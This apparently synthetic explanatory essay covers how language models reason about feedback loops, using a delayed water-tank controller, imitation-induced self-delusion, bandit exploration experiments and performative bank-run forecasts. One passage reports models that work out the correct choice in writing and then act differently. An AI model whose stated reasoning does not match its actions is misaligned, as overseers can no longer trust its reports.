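# How language models reason about feedback loops missing from their pre-training data

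## Feedback loops and what training text contains of them

A feedback loop is a chain of effects in which a system's output changes its own later input. A thermostat turns on a heater, the heater warms the room, and the warmer room changes what the thermostat does next. Large language models enter such loops as soon as people use them. When a model orders goods for a shop, its orders change the inventory it has to work with next month. If traders act on a model's forecasts, their trades may move the prices it forecasts. Any model that writes a long answer also takes its own earlier sentences as input for the later ones.

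In pre-training, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next piece of text in finished documents, and their predictions don't change those documents. How well such a model can reason about feedback loops depends first on how much finished text can convey about them.

### Loops, delay and stability

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary for Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray's engineering textbook on feedback, defines feedback as a connection between two or more changing systems in which each influences the other. The loop is closed when the connections form a cycle and open when something breaks the cycle. A heater on a timer works in open loop because it comes on at six whatever the temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by responding to the room's temperature and changing it through the heater. In a closed loop it makes little sense to separate cause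 from effect, so one has to work out the behaviour of the whole system.

Negative feedback opposes a deviation, as the thermostat does, and positive feedback enlarges it. The terms don't mean that the feedback is bad or good. Positive feedback drives a price bubble, for example, in which rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further.

A tank of water is enough to show the rest. Let x be the number of litres above a target mark (below it, if x is negative), and let a valve remove or add water at every step in proportion to the deviation that its gauge reports:

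x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here t counts the steps, k is how strongly the valve reacts, which engineers call the gain, and d is how many steps old the gauge's reading is. The water in the tank is a stock, an accumulated quantity. The water passing through the valve in one step is a flow, the rate at which the stock fills or drains. People easily confuse the two. If the inflow falls by half, the tank still fills, but more slowly.

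With k = 1.2 and a gauge without delay, if the tank is ten litres too full, the valve lets out twelve and leaves it two litres too low. The valve then adds 2.4 litres. The successive errors, in litres, are 10, −2, 0.4 and −0.08. Each correction overshoots by a fifth of the error it corrects, so the overshoots quickly become negligible.

Suppose the gauge runs one step late, nothing else changes, and the last two levels were both 10. The valve lets out twelve litres and the level drops to −2. The gauge still reads 10, so the valve lets out another twelve litres and the level drops to −14. The valve starts adding water only when the tank is far too low, and keeps adding it until the tank is far too full. With a weaker valve and the same late gauge, the level does settle, as the last column shows.

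| Step | k = 1.2, no delay | k = 1.2, delay of one step | k = 0.5, delay of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −14 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −11.6 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| 5 | about 0 | 19.1 | −1.3 |
| 6 | about 0 | 12.9 | 0 |
| 7 | about 0 | −10.1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | about 0 | −25.5 | 0.6 |

Delay is the time between an action and the moment its effect can be observed. The arithmetic is the same whether the gauge is slow or the pipe delivers the water to the tank one time step later.

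A loop is stable, in FBSwiki's wording, when "bounded disturbances give bounded errors": a limited push produces a limited deviation. For the tank there is an exact condition. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, credits it to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. In the letters used here, the deviation dies out if and only if

0 < k < 2·cos(dπ / (2d+1)).

With no delay, the upper limit on k is 2. A delay of one step lowers it to 1, two steps to about 0.62, and ten steps to about 0.15. The one-step case can be checked by hand. If the level is multiplied by a number λ at every step, the equation becomes λ² − λ + k = 0. The product of its two solutions is k, and when k exceeds a quarter they are complex numbers of equal size, √k. The level therefore swings, and the swings shrink if k is below 1 and grow if it is above. At k = 1.2 they grow by about 9.5 per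 cent a step.

The lower limit on k also matters because a negative k would mean a valve that adds water when the tank is already too full, which is positive feedback. With k = −0.2 and no delay, the level goes from 10 to 12 to 14.4 and keeps rising.

So the same rule, with the same gain, can correct a deviation or make it steadily worse, depending on one number that a casual description would probably leave out. This makes loops hard for a system that learns from descriptions. For example, "The valve opens when the level is too high" is true of both the stable tanks in the table and the unstable one.

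Engineers accept the risk because feedback can work even when they don't know exactly what is disturbing the system. The valve corrects the water level without information about why the tank was ten litres too full, and it keeps working if the tank leaks a little. FBSwiki lists this robustness to uncertainty as one of feedback's two key properties, and gives instability and the spread of sensor noise as drawbacks. The common PID controller responds to the present error, as the tank's valve does, but also to the accumulated past error and to how fast the error is changing, which helps it anticipate later errors to some extent.

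### How pre-training and post-training work

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual course of training. Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters to maximize the probability it gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, given the tokens before it. Web pages commonly make up a large part of this text, and the rest is books, scientific papers, program code and synthetic datasets. Some developers then add mid-training on a smaller, higher-quality selection, often of mathematics or code. A model with no training beyond these stages is called a base model.

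Suppose the corpus contains the third column of the table, and the model has reached "−2, −14, −11.6". The next number is 5.2. If the model gives most of its probability to −9 instead, training adjusts its parameters slightly to make 5.2 more likely. The model then predicts the following number from the original text, which contains 5.2, not −9. Training is a feedback loop of a kind, since every error changes the parameters, but the loop is open with respect to the text because the model's predictions don't change the documents.

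When the model is in use, its output feeds back into its context, the text it has available when it produces the next output. If it had written −9, it would have to continue from −9.

Post-training then turns the base model into one that follows instructions. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and increasingly they use reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. Chan and colleagues stress that the difference between base and post-trained models matters for any test of reasoning. A base model predicts the most likely continuation of a text, and for a textbook exercise that is sometimes a wrong answer followed by an explanation of the mistake. In one open pre-training corpus, they found a passage that demonstrates a common mistake in applying supply and demand, which is itself a small feedback problem. Theirs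 is a position paper and does not measure how often this happens. Still, the possibility is a good reason not to treat a base model's wrong account of a loop as proof that the model lacks the right one.

### Three degrees of absence

Pre-training text does not lack all loops equally.

Training text contains many descriptions of feedback loops. Textbooks routinely use thermostats and cruise control as examples, financial histories describe many speculative bubbles, and the stability condition for the delayed tank has been in print for decades. Only the experience of operating the valve is missing. If a base model cannot generate the claim that delay makes strong corrections dangerous, a shortage of text about it is probably not the cause.

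People seldom write step-by-step records of somebody acting inside a feedback loop. For the tank, such a record would list each reading and the valve setting the operator chose in response, including the mistakes. People are more likely to write a summary, such as that the operator overcorrected.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) gives the clearest account of this gap. It is a recipe for training coding agents, which are language models that repeatedly take actions and see the results. It starts from pull requests, the standard way programmers propose changes to shared code, and points out that they record which files changed but not how the programmer found them, what the programmer read first, or how failed tests shaped the next attempt. According to the paper, most code data consists of finished work and leaves out the repeated cycle of acting and observing that an agent goes through.

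*daVinci-Dev* shows how hard it is to fill this gap afterwards. Its larger dataset, 68.6 billion tokens, reconstructs the working process from merged pull requests. The files touched by the final change are presented as the files the programmer found, and a language model writes the connecting remarks. Files that the programmer opened but turned out not to need are missing. *daVinci-Dev* acknowledges that these reconstructions have the structure of an agent's work but not its dynamics. It therefore adds 3.1 billion tokens, under a twentieth of the total, from an agent working in real software environments, with real error messages and failed attempts included.

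Developers of other agents report the same shortage. *REDSearcher* (2026), on agents that search the web, states that pre-training "lacks experiential interaction with external environments", and *IQuest-Q1* (2026), on a model for command-line work, calls suitable records scarce and concentrated in few tasks. None of these works counts how many such records an ordinary corpus holds, and all of them present a method for making more, so "rare" is a practitioners' judgement, and it covers only coding and search. The number of logs from valves, warehouses or trading desks in web text is unknown.

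Other feedback loops run through the model's own outputs. The training corpus is completed before the model exists, so it cannot contain anything those outputs cause. Better data collection cannot fix this, although it would help with loops whose records are scarce.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat pre-training as learning to predict the pictures from a camera. The "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data: what people put on the internet, what a crawler collects, and what a filter keeps. They argue that the model offers no way to reach anything that could not pass through the camera into the data.

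A model that has learned the stability condition from text could still apply it to a tank under its own control, because the condition holds even for tanks that nobody has built yet. Hubinger and colleagues themselves think that a good enough predictor of text must have some model of the world that produces the text, and that world model might extend to the effects of the predictor's own outputs. They leave open whether it would extend to times later than the training data. The corpus certainly cannot supply the particulars of this predictor's own loops: how strongly it tends to correct, how people respond to its advice, and whether publishing its forecast makes the forecast come true. It can learn the tank equation from text, but it needs another source for its own value of k.

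### Earlier models' outputs, and training inside the loop

Training corpora now include text written by language models as well as by people. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 about one in four pages open to web crawlers had text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

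A page that a crawler can reach may not end up in a training corpus, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced one machine-generated page that did. It came from a maze built with Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in machine-generated nonsense. The web archive Common Crawl captured 53 pages of the maze during 2025, and one of them appeared in FineWeb, a public pre-training corpus built from that archive. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985. The case confirms that the filters let some machine-generated text through, but it reveals little about how much chatbot prose they let through, because a program far cruder than a language model wrote the nonsense.

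Developers deliberately add records of earlier models in action to training data. For *IQuest-Q1*, they built more than a million small software tasks, ran an agent on each, and put the valid and complete logs into mid-training. This makes otherwise scarce records of feedback loops common, at least for command lines. Some logs of this sort contain no loop. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a research agent, describes one source of training data in which the agent generates whole interactions from its pre-trained knowledge, without any response from an environment.

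When each generation of models learns partly from the previous one's output, the generations form a feedback loop. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses an idealised version in which every new model exactly reproduces the mixture of text it learned from. Suppose a tenth of that mixture is real text and the previous model wrote the rest. Each round then removes a tenth of the model's deviation from real text. This matches the tank example with k = 0.1 and no delay, so a deviation of 10 falls to 9, then 8.1, and so on towards zero. Without any real text, k is zero and any deviation persists. The paper itself concludes that a fairly small amount of real data keeps the process stable even when there is a lot of synthetic data.

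*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) compares a model learning from its own text with one learning from another model's text, using models that go on updating their parameters while in use. When a model learned from text that it was itself producing, its predictions of real text got much worse. Having a frozen copy of the original model produce the text instead removed 98.3 per cent of the damage in a model of 125 million parameters and 98.8 per cent in one of 760 million. One should not assume the effect would be the same size in most models in use, because both test models are tiny by present standards and most models in use keep their parameters fixed. But the experiment does show that a model can learn from AI text without learning from its own output, and that the effects differ.

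Post-training can put the model inside a feedback loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts the older practice of training agents on fixed records with training in live environments, where an agent acts, receives a result and changes its behaviour. *IQuest-Q1* uses reinforcement learning with feedback on whether the task succeeded, and *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes practice in a simulated environment before final training in the real one. A present-day agent trained in these ways has learned from the results of its own actions, so a feedback loop missing from its pre-training data may still have been part of its later training.

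The loops in these works, however, run through command lines, code repositories and search tools. A test suite usually returns results promptly, and its standards do not change because many people have submitted similar code. Training on such loops may therefore not include long delays, such as a supplier delivering six weeks late, or reactions to a model's output, such as traders responding to its forecast. Developers of commercial models rarely publish the full list of their training environments, so for many of the models in later experiments, outsiders cannot tell whether a given loop was new.

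### Describing a loop, predicting its course, acting well inside it

"Can a model reason about feedback?" covers at least three abilities, and the tank keeps them apart.

Describing the loop means saying what influences what, and in which direction. The level moves the gauge, the gauge moves the valve, the valve moves the level, and a delayed gauge reading leads to overshooting. Text helps a great deal with this kind of description.

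To predict the loop's course, one has to calculate each step or apply the stability condition to the specific numbers. Knowing that delays cause overshoot is not enough. With k = 1.2, a delay of one step and two starting levels of 10, the next four levels are −2, −14, −11.6 and 5.2. Lowering k to 0.9 makes the swings shrink instead of grow, although a verbal description of the loop would stay the same.

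Acting well means choosing the valve setting at each step. Suppose the delay is in the pipe, the level is 10, and an earlier setting has already released twelve litres that have yet to leave the tank. The fixed rule now orders another twelve out, which will bring the level to −14. A controller that counts the water already under way predicts a level of −2 and orders two litres in, so the level goes from 10 to −2 to 0 and stays there. The equation doesn't determine this choice; the controller has to keep track of its past actions and account for them in its next order.

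Some developers train for the link between the last two abilities. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) aims to give agents a "predict-then-act" habit, which presupposes that an agent may or may not forecast the consequences before it acts. But an agent can act well without a forecast. A thermostat controls a room's temperature quite well without describing or predicting anything. If a model keeps the level in a simulated tank steady, it may have understood the delay, or it may have found a cautious setting that suits this particular tank.

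The abilities also differ in the effect of a mistake. Someone who predicts the tank's fourth level as 9 litres instead of 5.2 is wrong by 3.8 litres, but the error doesn't affect the tank. An operator who makes the same error at the valve has to start the next step from the resulting level.

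## Learning to act from records of other people's actions

Suppose a model has to operate the tank's valve, and its training text includes the logs of skilled operators. It can predict what a skilled operator would do next and then do that. This can fail even if every prediction is right, because the operators may have known something that isn't in their logs.

### A prize, a frog and an expert who knows

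*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert finds out where the prize is and opens that box. A model then learns from many records of this game. Each record lists only the box the expert opened and what was inside, which is always the prize.

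Write θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box that somebody opens. The expert's habit is P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise. As a predictor of the expert, the model does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | a=1) = P(a=1 | θ=1)·P(θ=1) / [P(a=1 | θ=1)·P(θ=1) + P(a=1 | θ=2)·P(θ=2)]

= (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

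The model is now certain that the prize is in box 1. It is right, because the expert knew.

If the model takes the expert's place without being told where the prize is, it still gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks at random, say box 1. That choice enters its context in the same form as an expert's choice would, so the same arithmetic applies. Whichever box it picks, the model then assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, although the true chance is one half.

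Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when a model trained on records of other people's actions takes its own action as evidence about the world. This differs from ordinary mistakes that build up in a long context, because it can happen even when the model has learned the records perfectly.

### Conditioning and intervening

The step from "the expert opened box 1" to "the prize is in box 1" works because the prize's location caused the expert's choice. A random choice has no such cause. Causal notation marks an action of this sort as do(a). Whatever the model's chance q of picking box 1, it is the same for both locations of the prize, so it cancels:

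P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

P(prize | do(a=1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

Conditioning on an action means treating it as evidence about its causes as well as its effects. Intervening means setting the action oneself, which leaves only the inference to its effects. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a farm. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and rain and the sprinkler both make the pavement slippery. A farmer who notices that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and therefore about the rain. A farmer who sets the sprinkler to ten minutes learns nothing about the season, though the sprinkler wets the pavement just as much.

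The records may not show whether the prize's location determined the player's choice or the choice determined the location. If a generous host waited for the player to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the records would look exactly like the expert's, with each box opened half the time and a prize found every time. But with this host, a player who picks at random also gets the prize every time. Ortega and colleagues make the same point by reversing the order of the two variables in their equations. A model therefore has to get the direction of cause from something other than the counts, such as a sentence that explains who knew what.

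The delusion reinforces itself over many steps. Ortega and colleagues show this with a bandit, a standard exercise in which a player chooses among several levers, called arms, that each pay out with an unknown probability. The player sees the result only for the arm pulled. In their version, the best of five arms pays 75 per cent of the time and the other four pay 25 per cent. The expert in the records knows which arm is best but is a little erratic, pulling it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. With those numbers, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that arm 3 is the best after the model itself has pulled it.

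| What has happened | Own pulls as evidence | Own pulls as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| No pull yet | 20% | 20% |
| One pull, result unknown | 60% | 20% |
| One pull, which paid | 82% | 43% |
| One pull, which paid nothing | 33% | 8% |
| Four pulls, none of which paid | 80% | 0.3% |

Under the first treatment, each pull of arm 3 multiplies by six the odds that it is the best arm rather than any given other arm, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as a given bad one. A failure divides those odds by three, so even a failed pull doubles them. The model becomes more confident in arm 3 because it pulled it, then pulls it again. The failures are too weak as evidence to stop this positive feedback.

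Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of twenty pulls for each treatment. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm, and one of these pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 for five payouts. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs chose the best arm in at least four of the last five pulls. Six runs are only an illustration, but the table shows that bad luck was not the reason two of them settled on a wrong arm.

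### How far the argument reaches

The delusion needs a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influenced both the recorded action and what followed. If the record includes the prize's location, the expert's choice adds no information, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues state this limit and add that the effect may be negligible where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

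Confounders can go unrecorded in many parts of a feedback loop. Suppose a tank operator reads the weather forecast and opens the drain before a storm. The log lists only water levels and valve settings, so it shows an open drain followed by a steady level. A model that relied on this log would predict a steady level after opening the drain on a dry day, and it would empty the tank.

Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models by treating words as actions. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably looked, so the sentence is decent evidence about the menu. The same sentence is no evidence at all if a model produced it as a guess, but the words in the context are identical. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food chatbot keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it. They don't measure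 how often real language models do this.

Ordinary text mixes people who know with people who guess, and how much a model overestimates its own guesses probably depends on that mix. Suppose the records show people opening one of two boxes, only one of which holds a prize. If half of them knew where the prize was and half guessed, 75 per cent of the opened boxes held a prize, and a model that can't tell the two groups apart expects its own guess to succeed 75 per cent of the time. The right prediction for a guess is 50 per cent. A model could make that prediction from the same records if the text makes clear who was guessing and the model recognises that it is guessing too.

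More records don't remove the problem. Suppose that in training the model opens box 2, but the record comes from a day when the expert opened box 1. That record can't show what the model would have found. Other records show the expert opening box 2, but they all come from days when the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues offer a way to train the model if the expert is still available. The model makes its own move and sees the result, and then the expert shows what he would have done at that point. Because the model's moves in this training are unrelated to the prize's location, it learns not to treat them as evidence. How to achieve the same from stored records, which pre-training uses, was an open problem when they wrote in 2021.

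### What passive records can teach

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, has argued that a system which only fits observed data can't get beyond association, whatever objective it optimises. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) accept that discovering causes requires intervening somewhere, but dispute what people tend to conclude from Pearl's argument. They argue that a learner might pick up from records a general strategy for running experiments, then run its own once it can act.

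The first test used a small network that learned only by imitating an expert. Its environment had five variables, A to E, with causal links that changed in every episode. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the effects on the others, and then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. In every training episode, D had no influence on E, directly or through other variables, although the two could be correlated. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D.

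The learner still earned close to the maximum reward. Simpler strategies could have earned part of that reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the learner's choices with four of them: repeating the action that had given E its highest value, picking the variable that had moved E most, and following either of two measures of correlation. The learner's choices matched the expert's much better than they matched any of these. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, the learner also experimented correctly on sets of variables it had never seen anyone experiment on.

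"Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models" also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a written game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these properties mattered in each episode. The model could change an object's features to make it the odd one out and see whether choosing it earned a reward. It then had to choose among several objects, each unique in a different property. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which the property that mattered was always one of the same two, and the test used the third. Chinchilla chose correctly when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but failed to apply the strategy to the third property when they didn't.

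The language model's result is weaker than the small network's. Lampinen and colleagues used only three prompts per condition and selected the examples for how well they worked on the two familiar properties, so the test measures what the model can do with a good prompt. The third property was also new only in the sense that the prompt's examples did not cover it. Chinchilla's training data surely included a great deal about colours, shapes and textures, whereas the small network could not have learned from any other source that D could affect E.

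These successes don't contradict the two-box example. The expert in the five-variable game starts out ignorant of the links and has to experiment to find them. The record includes those experiments, so it contains everything that guides the expert's later choices. There is no hidden confounder of the kind Ortega and colleagues require, so imitating this expert doesn't produce delusions. The dispute therefore depends on whether the people in the records knew things that the reader can't see.

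Some records of actions in pre-training text include the reasoning behind them, and others leave it out. A scientific article reports the interventions, the results and the reasoning, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that such data is still interventional even though a model reads it passively. The pull requests used to train *daVinci-Dev* leave out what led the programmer to make the change. Explanations help because they supply some of the missing knowledge. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which property mattered. Learners that also had to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those with explanations about texture chose by texture.

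The experiments used only small causal structures without cycles, so they leave open whether the result extends to systems with cycles. One can redraw a cycle as a chain by giving each variable a separate copy for every time step, as the tank equation does with its levels. But the chain gets long, and with a delayed gauge an experimenter has to wait to see the effect of a change. In the five-variable game, the values before and after each intervention were visible immediately.

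### From a written rule to a working procedure

Records of people acting inside feedback loops are scarce, but descriptions of rules are common, so it matters whether a model can carry out a procedure it has only read about. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Programming by Backprop*, using short Python functions built at random from arithmetic, conditions and loops. For 100 functions, the models trained on both the source code and worked examples of running it on particular inputs. For another 100, they trained on the code alone. The models then had to give the output of one of these functions from its name and an input, without seeing the code.

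Before training, accuracy was zero, as expected for newly invented functions. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, reached 37 per cent after training first on the 100 functions with examples and then on the code of the others. Neither stage worked well alone. The model seems to have needed to learn how code in its training data relates to behaviour before it could get a usable procedure from code alone. It performed less reliably than when the code was in the prompt.

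A single piece of code taught the model about as much as 100 worked examples of the same function, not counting the first stage. Cook and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on three invented ciphers. When the examples mostly used a few common settings, as examples on the web do, the model did worse on the other settings. Training on the cipher's code gave more even performance, and combining the code with the lopsided examples worked best. A written rule might similarly correct for feedback-loop logs that cover only the usual delays, though Cook and colleagues didn't test this.

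All the models had already gone through pre-training and instruction tuning, so the experiment shows what further training on text can do, not what ordinary pre-training does. The functions also differ from the tank in that they run from input to output without anyone acting in between. Those with loops carry a value from one pass to the next, as the tank carries its level, so they resemble predicting the tank's course but don't involve choosing a valve setting.

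### Acting in order to learn

During pre-training, a language model sees the actual next word whatever it predicted, but in a bandit task it learns nothing about an arm it doesn't pull. A good player therefore explores, sometimes giving up a likely payout to learn more about the other arms. Without exploration, a player can avoid the best arm after an unlucky first pull and never discover the mistake.

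In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on multi-armed bandit problems without any extra training. In the main task, one of five arms gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm early and never returned to it in more than 60 per cent of the 500-round runs. Some other prompts produced the opposite failure, in which the model kept choosing all the arms about equally often, whatever the results.

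The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, room to reason step by step, and a program's summary of each arm's pulls and average payout. In a longer test of 40 runs, this setup never chose the best arm in the second half of the run in 3 per cent of cases. That rose to 12 per cent when GPT-4 was given the raw list of results instead of the summary. The rate was 2 per cent for a standard bandit algorithm and 47 per cent for a purely greedy one, which always takes the arm with the best average so far. So GPT-4 could explore when a program had already summarised the results for it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that in more complicated tasks it may be hard to know what the summary should contain.

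These models are now several generations old, and the finding matters mostly for the questions it raised. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why such failures happen in three sizes of Gemma2, an open model from Google. With ten arms and fifty steps, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions tried only 65 per cent of the arms on average, and the 2-billion-parameter version tried 40 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten steps, then kept to the best arm they had found.

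The smallest model also behaved much like the delusion in the boxes example. Schmied and colleagues gave it histories that repeated one action, and its confidence in that action rose with each repetition, regardless of the reward. It chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, which they suspect is a result of pre-training on other people's text. The tendency faded with size, and the 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action only 14 per cent of the time, acting greedily instead. The small model's behaviour does not prove that it inferred anything about a knowledgeable expert, because plain copying would look the same, so the experiment is at best suggestive evidence of self-delusion in language models.

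Greed is harder to explain away, because the largest model could usually work out the right choice. Schmied and colleagues asked it to apply a textbook algorithm called UCB, which adds a bonus to an arm's average payout if the player has rarely tried it, and then picks the highest total. The model wrote out the calculation and identified the right arm in 87 per cent of cases. Yet even when the calculation was right, it pulled that arm only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pulled the best of the arms it had already tried (the paper's introduction puts this at 64 per cent). This is the same gap between describing and acting as in the tank example, but here it appears within a single answer.

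When Schmied and colleagues forced the models to try every arm once at the start, the 27-billion model came close to UCB's results, so it could use information that it would not have gathered on its own. They also trained the 2-billion model on 32,000 runs of UCB playing, after which it did about as well as UCB. This is imitation of an expert from stored records, which fails with the boxes. It works here, as in the five-variable game, because UCB chooses using only the pulls and payouts that the learner can also see.

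*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) still finds a gap between how much models talk about exploring and how much they explore. It covers search problems in which a model proposes one candidate after another and sees how each performs. Models that reasoned in writing mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces. A second language model rated how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore, and the researchers compared this rating with how new the proposed candidates were. The correlation was zero for two measures of newness and weakly positive for another. Letting the models reason made them stay closer to what they had already tried. The researchers think the models do intend to explore and act on that intention, but the moves they choose don't yield much new information.

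*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meanings of options' names also bias how models explore them. A model trained on text has expectations about a lever called "premium" that it wouldn't have about lever 4. Those expectations may be useful in a shop but are misleading in a test. Explicit methods seem to improve exploration more than encouragement does. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), which briefly reviews this work, credits Nie and colleagues with showing that algorithmic support and fine-tuning improve exploration. It also cites Arumugam and Griffiths, who found that having a model carry out a classical exploration algorithm step by step can work much better than relying on a prompt to make it explore.

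### Whether practice on some tasks carries over to others

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from records of its own actions rather than other people's, and it chose those actions using only the information in its context. They carry no hidden information about where the prize is, so learning from their results shouldn't teach the model to treat them as clues. Training a model this way in the two-box game should make the delusion disappear in that game, but it's less clear what happens in a game the model has never practised.

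Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller Gemma2 models on bandit problems, rewarding them for their results. The bandits came from a pool of 512, which kept the models from memorising particular payouts. After training, both models lost less reward compared with perfect play, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12 per cent more of the arms, though neither explored as well as a proper bandit algorithm. Adding a bonus for untried arms during training raised the share of arms tried from 50 to 70 per cent. Training on tic-tac-toe raised the smaller model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 would mean that it won every game. These results are good evidence that practice helps within a type of task, but they don't show much about whether it helps across types.

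In one version of their experiment, Cook and colleagues first trained models on the code of all the functions, then trained them to run only some of them. Reinforcement learning on this subset improved performance on the other functions faster and more reliably than supervised training on worked examples, which at first tended to produce memorised answers. However, the other functions were of the same kind, and the models had already been trained on their code.

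*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider jump. Models had to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and some examples in the prompt. One language has just eight commands, which work on a tape of memory cells. The other, Befunge, lays its code out on a grid. The paper compared OpenAI's o1, which had undergone extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with models that had not, including GPT-4o.

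| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-command language: print two letters (ten examples) | 13% | 65% |
| Eight-command language: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Eight-command language: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print two letters (ten examples) | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorial | 0% | 0% |

Han and colleagues think reinforcement learning probably contributed to o1's lead. The lead is very large on two tasks, where no other model copied the characters more than 9 per cent of the time. On the other four rows o1 has little or no lead, and GPT-4o was slightly better at printing letters in Befunge. A general gain in reasoning should appear in both languages. o1 may also differ from GPT-4o in ways other than its reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Both models are from 2024, so the zeros in the table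 don't establish a limit on current models.

The same paper argues that pre-training on human records can hinder later reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues trained two programs to play Go on a small board. One first imitated games by the top 100 human players and then learned from rewards, while the other learned from rewards alone. They report that the early imitation limited what the first program later discovered. Gemma2's success with UCB suggests the opposite, but Gemma2 only had to match UCB, while a Go program is supposed to find moves that human players missed. Unlike a warehouse, Go also gives a clear result after every game and allows unlimited practice games.

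In Han and colleagues' tasks, the model writes a finished program rather than taking a series of actions and seeing the result of each, so the tasks test whether reasoning transfers but don't include a feedback loop. Transfer from loops with immediate feedback to loops with delayed feedback, such as the simulated supply chain in the Beer Game, is a further step. Measuring it would require training a model by reinforcement learning only on loops with immediate feedback, excluding delayed loops from all its training, and then having it place the orders in the Beer Game.

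## Predictions that change what they predict

A model that only makes forecasts can still change its later input. If people read a forecast and act on it, their actions change the event it predicted, and the changed event becomes part of the model's later input.

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, takes the word from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. The survey credits Perdomo and colleagues with bringing the idea to predictive models, and describes a repeating cycle in which someone fits a model to data and using the model then shifts the data.

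### A forecast that helps to cause a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and nervous readers withdraw their money. After publication, the true probability of a run is

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

If the paper prints a forecast of 0, or no forecast, the probability of a run is still 0.1. A forecaster who publishes 0.1 raises the true probability to 0.18. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, the solution of p = 0.1 + 0.8p. This is a fixed point, a value that the loop returns unchanged.

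Repeated correction would eventually bring the forecast to 0.5. If the model publishes 0.1, learns that the true probability was 0.18, publishes that, and keeps correcting, its distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each time, like the error in a tank with k = 0.2 and no delay. Coming within one percentage point takes seventeen corrections, and the model won't get that many tries in a bank run. It has to work out 0.5 in advance, which requires knowing how strongly the published forecast affects the true probability, the 0.8.

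As in the two-box game, past records are a poor source for that number, because people who announced a high probability of a run often knew that the bank was weak. A model will overestimate the effect of publication if it attributes every run after a high forecast to it, and will miss the effect if it attributes them all to the forecasters' good information.

A loop can also have several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a bank-run function with three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Announcing a 0.5 probability of a run leads to a true probability of 0.476, and announcing 0.7 leads to 0.718. A newspaper that kept updating its forecast to match the resulting probability would therefore drift away from 0.6, towards 0.1 if it started below 0.6 and towards 0.9 if it started above.

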